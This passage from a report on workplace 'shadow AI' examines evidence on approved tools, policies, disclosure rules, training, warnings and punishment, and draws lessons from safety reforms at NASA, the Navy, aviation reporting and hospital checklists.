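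Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, is expanding staff access to Copilot and Gemini through its normal login. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* quotes Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, Girish Nadkarni, who wants approved tools to be easier to use than ones people pay for themselves. The health system relies on announcements, staff meetings and a help service to tell people what is available, and it doesn't penalize unapproved use. The article includes no figures on whether unapproved use has fallen.

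These accounts show that staff will use an approved chatbot in large numbers. They don't show that it replaced unapproved tools, because none of them includes a count of unapproved use before and after the chatbot arrived. Any share of Stanford's conversations, from none to all, could have replaced private ChatGPT sessions.

No traceable study supports the often-repeated claim that approved tools cut unauthorized AI use by 89 percent. Nobody can check who was counted, over what period, or whether phones were included, so an employer should disregard the figure.

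### What became of 27 hidden systems

When staff have built a tool themselves, organizations have options besides blocking it or supplying an approved one. Between 2015 and 2016, researchers interviewed business and IT staff, mostly at medium-sized and large organizations based in Germany and Switzerland, about 27 formerly hidden IT systems. The systems ranged from one for routing trucks to a database for planning IT work.

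| What the organization did | Systems |
|---|---|
| Retired the system without a replacement | 4 |
| Replaced it | 11 |
| Kept it and handed it to the IT department | 4 |
| Kept it in the business unit that had built it | 8 |

The organizations kept 12 of the 27 systems. Of the 15 they discontinued, 14 had both technical faults, such as outdated software, and human weaknesses, such as dependence on a single developer or an unreliable supplier. Most of the systems they kept had neither problem. The organizations were also more likely to keep large systems, discontinuing only two of the eight.

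Replacing hidden tools went more smoothly where the IT department and the business unit trusted each other. At one IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database that only he fully understood, and its unreliable data had led to serious planning failures. The firm kept his knowledge by involving him in setting up the new system rather than blaming him. Replacement could also lead staff to create new hidden tools. At another organization, they built extra spreadsheets to make up for what the new customer system lacked.

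The study has limits. For most systems, the researchers heard from only one person, who could describe what the organization did but not prove that it was the safe choice. People were willing to discuss only some of their systems, and the study predates chatbots. It is most relevant to home-made scripts and agents, which resemble those old databases much more than a chatbot in a browser tab does. An engineer's unlisted agent that works well and has limited access may be worth adopting, provided somebody else learns how it works.

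### How one firm could test both policies

An employer can run its own trial instead of waiting for a published one. Suppose a firm has 500 employees in 20 equal-sized teams and can't give everyone the approved tool at once. It randomly picks ten teams to get the tool now and gives it to the others three months later. In an anonymous survey beforehand, covering all devices, 40 percent of each group say they use unapproved AI.

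After three months, the figure is 22 percent in the teams with the tool and 34 percent in those still waiting. Use fell by 18 points in the first group. It also fell by 6 points in the second, perhaps because of a news story about a leak, so the tool accounts for about 12 points of the drop. A manager who looked only at the first group would credit the tool with all 18. The 12-point estimate could be off by 8 points either way by chance, or by more if teammates copy one another, but it's still better evidence than any of the figures above.

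The firm can test a block in the same way, by introducing it in half the teams of each group. Some teams would then have only the tool, some only the block, some both and some neither. The firm should exclude clearly dangerous uses from the experiment and stop them everywhere immediately.

### What to decide, and in what order

Employers should start by blocking any use that sends personal or confidential data to a service nobody has assessed, and any service they would not accept for any purpose. They shouldn't wait until they have a replacement. All the Australian operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, and 43 percent of Netskope's organizations block it too. The block can often be narrow. An employer can stop file uploads to a site without blocking the whole site, and one Australian operator switched off agent functions but left basic features available. Employers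 should also limit who can download sensitive records, because this also protects against uploads from home.

A sensible first task to move to an approved tool is one that many people do, that the firm wants done, and that now depends on private accounts. For example, sixty people who summarize contracts in a free chatbot should come before three who use one to make pictures for slides. The people who do the task should try the approved tool on their own documents before the firm buys it, since the sixty would keep using the free chatbot if the new tool couldn't read scanned contracts. Sometimes the firm already owns a suitable product, but staff don't know what it can do.

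Approval then has to be quick enough that people will wait for it. No study gives a safe number of days, and the practical limit depends on the work. For someone with a report due on Friday, an answer in four months is effectively a refusal. Sunny Kumar, a physician and venture capitalist, told TechTarget that procurement and security clearance can delay adoption in health care by months or years. Nadkarni blames a governance system designed to assess one use at a time.

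That system breaks down when requests arrive faster than the firm can assess them. If staff make ten requests a month and the firm can assess six, the queue grows by four a month. After a year it holds 48 requests, and a new one has to wait eight months. Hiring more assessors or assessing fewer requests would help. If the four questions about data, output, undoing and checking show that five of the ten requests only need recording, the firm can answer those within a day or two and has time to assess the other five. For an urgent request that needs assessment, the firm can grant a temporary exception for harmless data, with an end date, since without one the exception is likely to become the normal way of working.

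The last decision is when to block unapproved accounts for ordinary, low-risk work. Some Australian operators did this only after they had supplied an alternative, which seems the right order. A firm should block them once the approved tool has passed its test on real tasks, everyone who needs an account has one, and most of those people have used it. Before the block takes effect, the firm should ask the people who still use both kinds of account what the approved one lacks.

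Supplying an approved tool before blocking others does not guarantee that informal use will stop, since such use was common at every Australian operator but one. The firm therefore needs to repeat its anonymous survey after the block and ask about phone use. Suppose the number of people using the old chatbot on laptops falls from 200 to 10, while the number who use it only on a phone rises from 50 to 150. The firm would see 190 fewer users in its log, but the true reduction would be 90, because more than half of the people who disappeared from the log had switched to phones. In that case, the firm should find out what is wrong with the approved tool before it tightens the block further.

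## What written rules, training and warnings change

Even after an employer has blocked the worst services and supplied a decent assistant, safety still depends on what staff paste into it and whether they check its output. Most employers try to influence this with a written policy, a training course or an on-screen warning. Any of these can teach people without changing what they do. Researchers often measure only what people learned, because a quiz is much easier to run than an audit of real work.

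### What people with a policy know

Many staff don't know whether their employer has an AI policy. In a survey by LexisNexis (2026), which sells legal research and AI tools, 28 percent of professionals said their organization had no policy on generative AI, and 42 percent were not sure. Guidance for specific jobs is uncommon. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) describes a survey of 1,020 employees, of whom 21 percent had clear AI guidelines for their own role.

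*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Of these, 103 said their employer had rules on generative AI. The most common rules required staff to anonymize what they entered, leave out personal information, or use only documents up to a certain level of confidentiality. All respondents took a test of eleven true-or-false statements about how ChatGPT handles data, with "unsure" answers counted as wrong.

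On average, people answered 36 percent of the eleven questions correctly. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information. Those whose employer had rules did better, but still scored below 40 percent. The correlation between having rules and knowing more was 0.15, which corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points, or just over half a question.

Even this small gap may not come from the rules. The researchers acknowledge that organizations that worry about privacy may both write policies and employ better-informed people. The survey also counted employees who didn't know about their employer's policy as having none, and those employees are probably unaware of other things about privacy too.

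The only behaviour the study measured was how often people used ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task. It didn't measure what they pasted into it. People with a policy used ChatGPT for about 0.65 more kinds of task on average, so rules don't seem to deter staff from using it. People who worried about privacy used it less if they had no policy, but worry made no detectable difference among people who had one. Nirschl and colleagues think that policies give people guidance to rely on in place of their own judgment. Another possibility is that a policy reassures people who had good reason to worry, since most of them didn't know what happened to their data.

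The researchers also suggest that having a policy matters more than what is in it, because they found little difference between rules about who may use AI and rules about how. I wouldn't rely on that, because they had only 103 people to compare, many of whom were under several rules at once, and they again measured how much people used AI, not how safely they used it.

### Rewriting a vague rule

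The wording of a rule matters. Many of the people Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed in Australia described employees who did not know what counted as sensitive information when using a chatbot, or which tools they were allowed to use. One company in *AI Tool Use and Adoption in Software Development by Individuals and Organizations* (2024), an interview study, allowed ChatGPT only with "level one data". That rule is much clearer than "nothing sensitive", provided staff know the level of each document.

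A rule can also name the purpose and the check. A housing association might rewrite its policy for letters about repairs like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do not enter sensitive information. | You may paste in the draft letter and the repair dates. First take out names, addresses, health details and bank details. |
| Purpose | Use approved AI tools for appropriate tasks. | Use the approved assistant to shorten or reword letters about repairs. Do not use it to decide who gets a repair. |
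| Check | Review all output carefully. | Before you send the letter, open the repair record and compare every date and amount with it. |

A new employee could follow the second version without guessing what "appropriate" means. An auditor could count how many letters went out before anyone opened the repair record. The rewritten rule also makes it harder to claim that the policy was unclear. It covers only one task, though, so staff need a named person who can quickly answer questions about other tasks.

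None of these studies tested whether precise wording changes behaviour. The association could find out by giving the new rule to half its teams and comparing how often each half opens the repair record. A quiz on the rule would show only whether people understood it.

### What happens when analysts disclose AI use

Some policies require staff to disclose when they have used AI. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) tested how managers react to this disclosure. Two master's students with consulting experience acted as junior analysts at a consulting firm. They wrote four research briefs for invented clients without using AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT. Ninety-two of the firm's managers each compared the two versions of one or two briefs. The researchers randomly chose which managers to tell how the students had produced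 each version.

| | 49 managers who did not know | 43 managers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AI had contributed to the AI-assisted version | 78% | 84% |
| Thought AI had contributed to the version without AI | 73% | 44% |
| Quality of the AI-assisted version, on a 7-point scale | 0.39 higher | 0.17 higher |
| Estimated hours behind the AI-assisted version | About the same | About a quarter fewer |

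When AI use wasn't disclosed, managers couldn't tell the versions apart and suspected AI in both. When it was, they thought the analysts had put about a quarter less work into the AI-assisted version. That version had actually taken longer, because the students made it by revising a finished brief.

Yang and colleagues also write that disclosure wiped out the AI-assisted version's quality advantage. The advantage shrank from 0.39 to 0.17 points, but a change of that size could easily be chance. The evidence that analysts lose credit for their effort is much stronger.

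Disclosure had one clear benefit. Among managers who did not know about the AI, those most worried about false information and leaks were the most inclined to forbid it, but this link disappeared among managers who knew. However, disclosure did not make the average manager more willing to allow AI.

The students had no choice about disclosing, so the experiment can't show whether a rule would make real analysts disclose. Its results do give analysts a reason not to, on top of the social penalty for admitting AI use. Statements that no AI was involved are also of limited use, since 44 percent of the managers who received one didn't believe it.

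Yang and colleagues therefore recommend combining disclosure with monitoring, shared responsibility for errors and credit for AI-assisted work, though they haven't tested the combination. I think a disclosure rule should also have people say what they checked, as in "AI drafted section 2, and I compared its figures with the client's accounts." A manager can verify that statement, but would mostly take "AI assisted with this report" as a reason to mark the report down.

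### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

In Lenovo's survey, 31 percent of AI users had received no formal training in using AI at work, according to Quinn in *Up to a Third of Enterprise AI Use is Unmanaged, Finds Lenovo*. Help Net Security adds that 74 percent of the employees surveyed would find more or better training on AI-related security risks reassuring. These figures show that many employees lack training and many want more of it, but not that training would make anyone safer.

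The best evidence on that comes from phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. People in one group who clicked the link saw only an error page. Those in the other four saw a training page, either plain text or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

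Across ten emails, the click rate averaged about 14 percent without training and about 12 percent with it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more from one email to another, as these four show.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
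| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Without the control group, a manager who sent the vacation email in spring and the login email in autumn would have seen clicks fall by about 90% and might well have credited the training.

The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, about one in ten in the first month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. The trial is therefore a poor test of how a lesson affects someone who takes it, though it is a good test of what this kind of programme does for an organization.

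People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of falling for a later phishing email than those who left it unfinished. People who completed several text pages did worse with each additional page. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something. They reason that if only careful people finished their training, those who finished the text pages should have done better too. This is plausible, but answering every question in an exercise takes more commitment than clicking a button under a text, so different kinds of people may have finished each type of training.

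The medical centre also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. Ho and colleagues conclude that the course gave no clear benefit, partly because earlier studies found that what people learn in such training fades within months. But this part of the study had no untrained group, so the results would look the same if the course had a small, lasting effect.

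An earlier trial found signs that training can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half the participating employees saw an optional training page if they clicked on a fake email. In that group, 801 employees clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study that included interviews with 25 employees, suggests that training may make people overconfident.

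### How far this carries over to AI

The 1.7-point figure can't be applied to AI. Phishing works because the victim doesn't recognize the email, whereas a grants officer who pastes a list of applicants into a chatbot can see what she is sending. She may not know where the data goes, in which case a five-minute lesson could make a real difference, and the low scores in Nirschl's test suggest that many people need one. But if she knows and pastes the list anyway to meet a deadline, the lesson will probably change nothing.

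Checking AI output is more like spotting phishing, since people have to notice a rare error among many harmless items while busy with something else. I also expect the lack of engagement to carry over, since staff who close a page about phishing within ten seconds are unlikely to study one about invented citations.

A firm can test its own training if it is looking for a large effect. To detect a fall from 14 to 12 percent reliably, it would need more than 4,000 people in each group, trained and untrained. To detect a fall from 40 to 20 percent in the share of people who miss a planted error, it would need about 80 in each. The firm should repeat the test some months later and only then train the untrained group.

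European Union law requires some effort of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 4 of the AI Act in July. Under the amended article, organizations that provide or deploy AI systems must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems for them, taking into account those people's knowledge and the context of use. The organizations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

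An employer could probably meet that duty with a course that changes nobody's behaviour. The think tank interface knows of no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. Before the amendment, the European Commission advised that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That advice is consistent with the phishing results on static text.

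### Warnings as someone pastes

Data loss prevention software can warn employees just as they try to send a customer's record to a chatbot, which is an advantage over training they took months earlier. According to Netskope figures reported by Intelligent CIO Africa, 65 percent of enterprises use such warnings with AI apps, and 57 percent of users changed what they were doing after receiving one, which implies that the other 43 percent carried on.

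These figures are probably from 2024. The lack of a control group matters less than usual because the warning appears after someone has started to send the data, so most of these people would presumably have gone ahead without it. The bigger problem is that "changed" would cover a person who deleted the customer's name, one who gave up on the chatbot and one who retyped the record on a phone.

Netskope's average also can't show whether the effect fades. If people heeded 80 percent of their first few warnings and 40 percent of later ones, and about two in five warnings were among those first few, the average would still be close to 57 percent. In a firm that kept hiring, the average could hold steady for years while each employee heeded a smaller and smaller share of warnings.

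Warnings seem likely to lose their effect when people see them often. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused the dangerous command far less often late in a session than early on. Completion of training sessions at UC San Diego Health didn't fall with repetition: people completed 23 percent of their first sessions and 24 percent of repeat ones. But they saw at most one session a month, and a completion rate that low doesn't have much room to fall.

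False alarms probably make the problem worse. Suppose that 2 in every 100 pastes are dangerous, and the software flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 pastes, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49, so nearly three quarters of warnings are false. Staff who learn to click past them are responding sensibly. If the firm cuts the share of harmless pastes flagged to 1 percent, only about 10 of 28 warnings are false.

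So a firm should warn about only a few things, and each warning should name the data detected and link to an approved tool for the same task. The firm should compare how people respond to their first, fifth and twentieth warning. When data clearly must not leave the firm, a block is safer than a warning that 43 percent may ignore. Software can also remove confidential details before a prompt is sent. Three interviewees in *AI Tool Use and Adoption in Software Development by Individuals and Organizations* worked at companies that had set up some form of this. Such software doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can miss some details.

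### The threat of punishment

Employers often back their rules with a threat of punishment. Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that such threats work better when people expect the punishment to be more certain and more severe. Information-security surveys have produced conflicting results about which matters more. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) found that severity discouraged misuse more than certainty did. *Encouraging Information Security Behaviors in Organizations* (Herath and Rao, 2009) found that people intended to comply more when they thought detection was likely, but less when they expected harsh punishment. Both studies measured intentions, and both predate chatbots.

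Some experimental evidence comes from phishing. Ho and colleagues report that in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The email also reminded people that phishing exists, and Ho and colleagues think this reminder, not the threat, explains most of the benefit.

Harsh penalties aren't enough if nobody detects violations. The threat of dismissal did not stop the Bedford pilots from skipping their checks, because nobody was reading the flight recorder. AI use often goes undetected too. An employee who pastes a confidential document into an AI tool once a week, with a 1 percent chance of detection each time, has about a 60 percent chance of getting through a working year unnoticed, however harsh the penalty.

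The main objection to punishment is that it makes people hide their mistakes. In a hypothetical firm, staff make 100 serious mistakes with AI in a year. They report 40, and monitoring finds 10 of the other 60. When the firm starts punishing everyone it catches, mistakes fall to 80, but staff report only 8 and monitoring finds 12 of the other 72. That leaves 60 mistakes undiscovered, up from 50.

| | Before | After |
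|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 100 | 80 |
| Mistakes the firm knows about | 50 | 20 |
| Mistakes nobody can fix | 50 | 60 |

The firm would record a 60 percent fall in mistakes, but the true fall would be 20 percent, and more mistakes would be hidden than before. These numbers are invented, and punishment could do more good than harm if it deterred more people or silenced fewer. But a firm that learns of most mistakes from its own staff could lose much of that information.

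It makes sense to punish people who hide a leak, or who keep sending forbidden data after someone has explained the rule and offered a workable alternative. Someone who reports a first mistake the same day gives the firm its best chance of getting the data deleted, and punishing that person would teach colleagues to keep quiet.

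## How safety-critical industries restored their standards, and whether it lasted

Rules, training and warnings mostly act on individual employees. After serious accidents, some industries also changed the organization: who could stop the work, how long an exception could last, what happened to people who reported mistakes, and who decided how a checklist was used. Some of these changes have years of follow-up data, which no employer yet has for AI.

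### Authority to stop the work

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the wing. The shuttle was not designed to shed foam, but it had done so for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job. The agency had accepted burned O-rings in much the same way before it lost Challenger in 1986, and had made reforms after that accident.

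The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch. The Commission recommended a safety office that was independent of the programs it checked and had direct authority across the agency.

NASA carried out part of this. It opened a safety office at headquarters in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over safety staff at the space centers, who still depended on the programs for funding. In 1990 Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. NASA never centralized the funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 programs were "buying" safety services from the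 centers, so the amount of checking depended on each program manager's budget. One official held four overlapping roles and had to independently assess his own activities.

Later cost cuts weakened the checks further. NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor in 1996 and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. A review team warned in 1999 that the program was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch, which would have let it stop any flight.

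That October, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the problem a lower status than similar foam losses had received and put off the deadline for fixing it until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The Challenger commission had criticized NASA for reversing the burden of proof in the same way.

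The reforms after Challenger may have made the shuttle safer. The redesigned booster joint never caused another loss, and the shuttle flew 87 missions before the next accident, compared with 24 before Challenger. But two accidents are too few to show whether the risk fell.

The Board's finding that the old pattern had returned isn't independent support for Diane Vaughan's theory. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter that makes this case. The evidence about money and authority is stronger, because outside reviewers had reported the problem several times before the accident.

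The Board compared NASA with organizations that had done better. The US Navy started its SUBSAFE program two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Under SUBSAFE, a program manager can't relax a safety requirement without approval from both the technical authority responsible for it and a separate body that verifies compliance. The Navy's reactor program had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It had also taught over 5,000 of its people about Challenger, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

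A third organization, the Aerospace Corporation, independently verifies that rockets are ready for US Air Force launches. The Board put the failure rate at 2.9 percent with this check and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Independence probably explains only some of that gap, since the two kinds of launches may have had different rockets and budgets. The Board chose these organizations for their good records and didn't look for independent safety bodies that had failed.

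The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the care NASA took after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time". A partial test of that prediction came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. When NASA released an investigation in February 2026, it admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. According to SpaceQ, the investigation also found that people saw the leaders as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent. Commercial pressure had clearly returned, but this time it did not decide how the crew came home. NASA flew the capsule back empty and brought the astronauts back in another spacecraft.

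NASA's reforms suggest that a safety office needs both the power to stop work and money the program doesn't control. The headquarters office had too little of either, and creating it may even have done some harm. The Board thought the many changes after Challenger had encouraged people to believe the system was safe.

### Exceptions that expire

NASA also left many exceptions in place without checking whether they were still justified. The Board counted 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three quarters. More than 36 percent of those waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

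Expiry dates did not stop US Navy ships from sailing after their crews' certifications had lapsed. A warship's crew must hold and renew certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. In the summer of 2017, two destroyers based in Japan, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. CNN (2017) reported that in June of that year, eight of the Navy's 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

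Pendleton (2017) testified for GAO in *Navy Readiness* that the share of expired certifications on these ships had risen more than fivefold in under two and a half years. Over two thirds of those certifications had been expired for at least five months. The last two rows of this table come from his later testimony, *Navy and Marine Corps* (Pendleton, 2018).

| Date | Expired certifications, cruisers and destroyers based in Japan |
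|---|---|
| January 2015 | 7% |
| June 2017 | 37% |
| September 2017 | 41% |
| November 2018 | 9% |

The Navy's planned schedule for ships based in Japan set aside no time for training, so crews had no time to renew their certifications. Sailors called the result "train on the margins". Ships based in the United States had 26 percent of their schedule set aside for training, and their crews were nearly always fully certified before they deployed. GAO had pointed out the lack of training time in Japan in May 2015, and the Navy had agreed and drawn up new schedules, but more than two years later it was still reviewing them.

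After the collisions, the Navy required several senior officials to approve any waiver for a ship to operate uncertified. It also sent a dedicated training group to work with crews in Japan, and Stars and Stripes reports that Pendleton gave the group much of the credit for the recovery. The newspaper reports that 3 percent of certifications were expired in November 2018, but that figure covers only ships in operational status. Because the Navy changed the waiver rule and added trainers at about the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed, though the rule alone might have kept uncertified ships in port without getting any crews certified.

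The figures show that crews regained their certifications within 14 months, but they don't measure how well those crews could steer a ship. GAO's 2019 review of officer training, *Navy Readiness*, found that the Navy had greatly expanded its ship-driving courses but had no plan to test ship-driving skills routinely or collect feedback from the whole fleet.

The workload behind the lapses proved harder to change. In group discussions on two ships in Japan in 2018, many sailors still described 100-hour weeks, and the extra training kept them even busier. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) cites an earlier finding that only 14 percent of officers were getting adequate sleep, and that the Navy still routinely assigned too few people to its ships. The fleet's standard is at least 7.5 hours available for sleep each day, but HSToday reports an average of 6.26 hours available and 5.25 hours slept.

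The Navy seems to have succeeded on certifications because it made exceptions harder to get and the standard easier to meet. An employer that makes AI exceptions harder to get while its assessors are still four months behind has not made its standard easier to meet.

More signatures don't always make an exception safer, either. An approver who assumes the other three have read the file only adds delay. NASA's launch reviews also required a signature from every responsible party, and the Columbia board thought this left no one accountable.

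### Reporting without punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the agency that received their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

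The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 sets out what a pilot gains by reporting. NASA removes the names from each report and sends the pilot a dated slip as proof. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension under these conditions:

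- The pilot reported it within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.
- It did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about hazards. Nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented. American flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also gained better warning systems, radar and training in that time, and no comparable group of pilots went without a reporting system.

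The reports can't measure how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them. NASA treats the number of reports about a problem as the minimum number of times it occurred. The immunity probably also affects which errors people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar may have recorded it and has a strong reason to report, while one who misreads a chart and notices in time has less to gain from immunity.

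A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign. Suppose staff make 400 mistakes with AI one year and report 10 percent of them, then make 300 the next year and report 40 percent. Reports would triple from 40 to 120 while mistakes fell by a quarter. A manager with a target of fewer reports would miss it despite the improvement.

The system works as a source of warnings because the body that receives reports can't punish anyone and the person reporting gets something of value. Few company hotlines meet either condition.

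### Checklists and who owns them

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that enter along it can kill the patient. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported on 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections. Staff used a checklist based on five practices: washing hands, covering the patient fully with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing unnecessary tubes.

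The checklist was only part of the program. Each unit had a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, received its own infection figures and kept the supplies in one place. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

The average infection rate fell by more than 80 percent in 18 months. A follow-up study of 90 of the units found that the rate was even lower after three years, although many quality projects fade once the researchers leave. The other 13 units might have done worse, but only much worse results would have changed the overall finding.

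However, the Michigan study had no comparison group, and an English program showed why it needed one. *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) introduced similar measures to groups of units in stages, so units still waiting for training could serve as a comparison.

| Program | Before | After | What it could be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 1.4 after 18 months, 1.1 after three years | Nothing |
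| England, adult units, infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.7 | 1.5 after 20 months | Units waiting for training, where rates were already falling |
| Ontario, deaths after surgery | 0.71% | 0.65% | Nothing |
| Ontario, complications after surgery | 3.86% | 3.82% | Nothing |

Infections in English intensive care units fell by 60 percent, but no faster after staff were trained than before. A simple before-and-after study would not have shown this. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care also fell, which a checklist used inside the unit is unlikely to have caused. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections.

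Some of Michigan's fall may have had a similar cause, but a general trend probably can't explain all of it, because the drop was steep and began within three months. England also had less room to improve, since it started at about half of Michigan's rate after years of national campaigns.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team pause before, during and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity. In a pilot at eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

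"Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada" found no significant benefit. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percent in the odds of death to a rise of about 3 percent, so a modest benefit is possible. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody observed whether teams paused and talked or just ticked the boxes. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many of them had probably not really used it.

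Checklists may need staff to see them as their own in order to succeed, but none of these studies isolated that factor. Researchers who observed English units for a companion study found that staff often saw the program as one more government initiative, whereas Michigan's had come from fellow clinicians. The three programs also differed in country, starting rate and type of procedure, and the Ontario study measured deaths and complications across all kinds of surgery, which one checklist can affect only slightly.

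It would make sense to let teams that use AI decide how to check its output, as long as the check itself stays mandatory. Claims handlers, for example, may know that opening the file before drafting works better than opening it afterwards. But letting them remove the file from the list of required checks would change the original standard.

### Versions for AI use

An employer could start with an amnesty for informal AI use, including deliberate use. Aviation's immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and most informal AI use is deliberate. Under the same rules, an employee who knowingly uses a private account would get no protection, so she would have no reason to declare it.

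An amnesty might run for four weeks. Staff name the tool, account, task and kind of data, and nobody faces discipline for anything they declare, including use they knew was forbidden. The amnesty does not cover anyone who carries on after being told to stop. It also doesn't remove the firm's legal duty to report a data breach, and staff should know this before they fill in the form.

The first week probably matters most. If ten people declare a tool and all ten lose it with nothing in its place, others will hear about it and may not come forward. The firm should stop the dangerous uses at once, record the harmless ones and give everyone else a date for a decision. It can then compare the number of declarations with its earlier estimate. If it estimated from surveys and logs that 280 to 400 people use unapproved AI and 140 come forward, the amnesty has reached 35 to 50 percent of them.

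After the amnesty ends, people can keep reporting problems through a near-miss channel. A consultant who finds an invented reference an hour before a deadline will usually delete it and say nothing, so the next team can't learn from it. Reports should cover what the AI produced or did, how somebody noticed, and what would have happened if nobody had. Someone outside the reporter's line of management should receive each report, remove the names and tell everyone what to look for. As with survey answers, reports from small teams are best combined with others before publication.

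An independent reviewer is harder to arrange. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give their safety staff the authority to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to override them. Objections would be recorded, answered in writing and escalated through a separate reporting chain. They haven't tested this in an AI company. They also argue that the normalization of unsafe practice works through people following the rules, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough.

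An ordinary employer can apply the same idea by choosing a reviewer whose budget and bonus don't depend on the project. However, an outsider may not understand the work. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in AI, where knowledge about advanced systems builds up inside the companies that develop them. The Navy's reactor program addresses it by making the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate department of auditors. Similarly, a firm could borrow a claims specialist from another region to review how a claims team uses AI.

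An organization can use its records to check whether a reviewer is independent. If a reviewer has approved 200 uses and stopped none, the uses may all have been good, or the reviewer may be unable to refuse. Planting a few bad requests would help show which explanation is right.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

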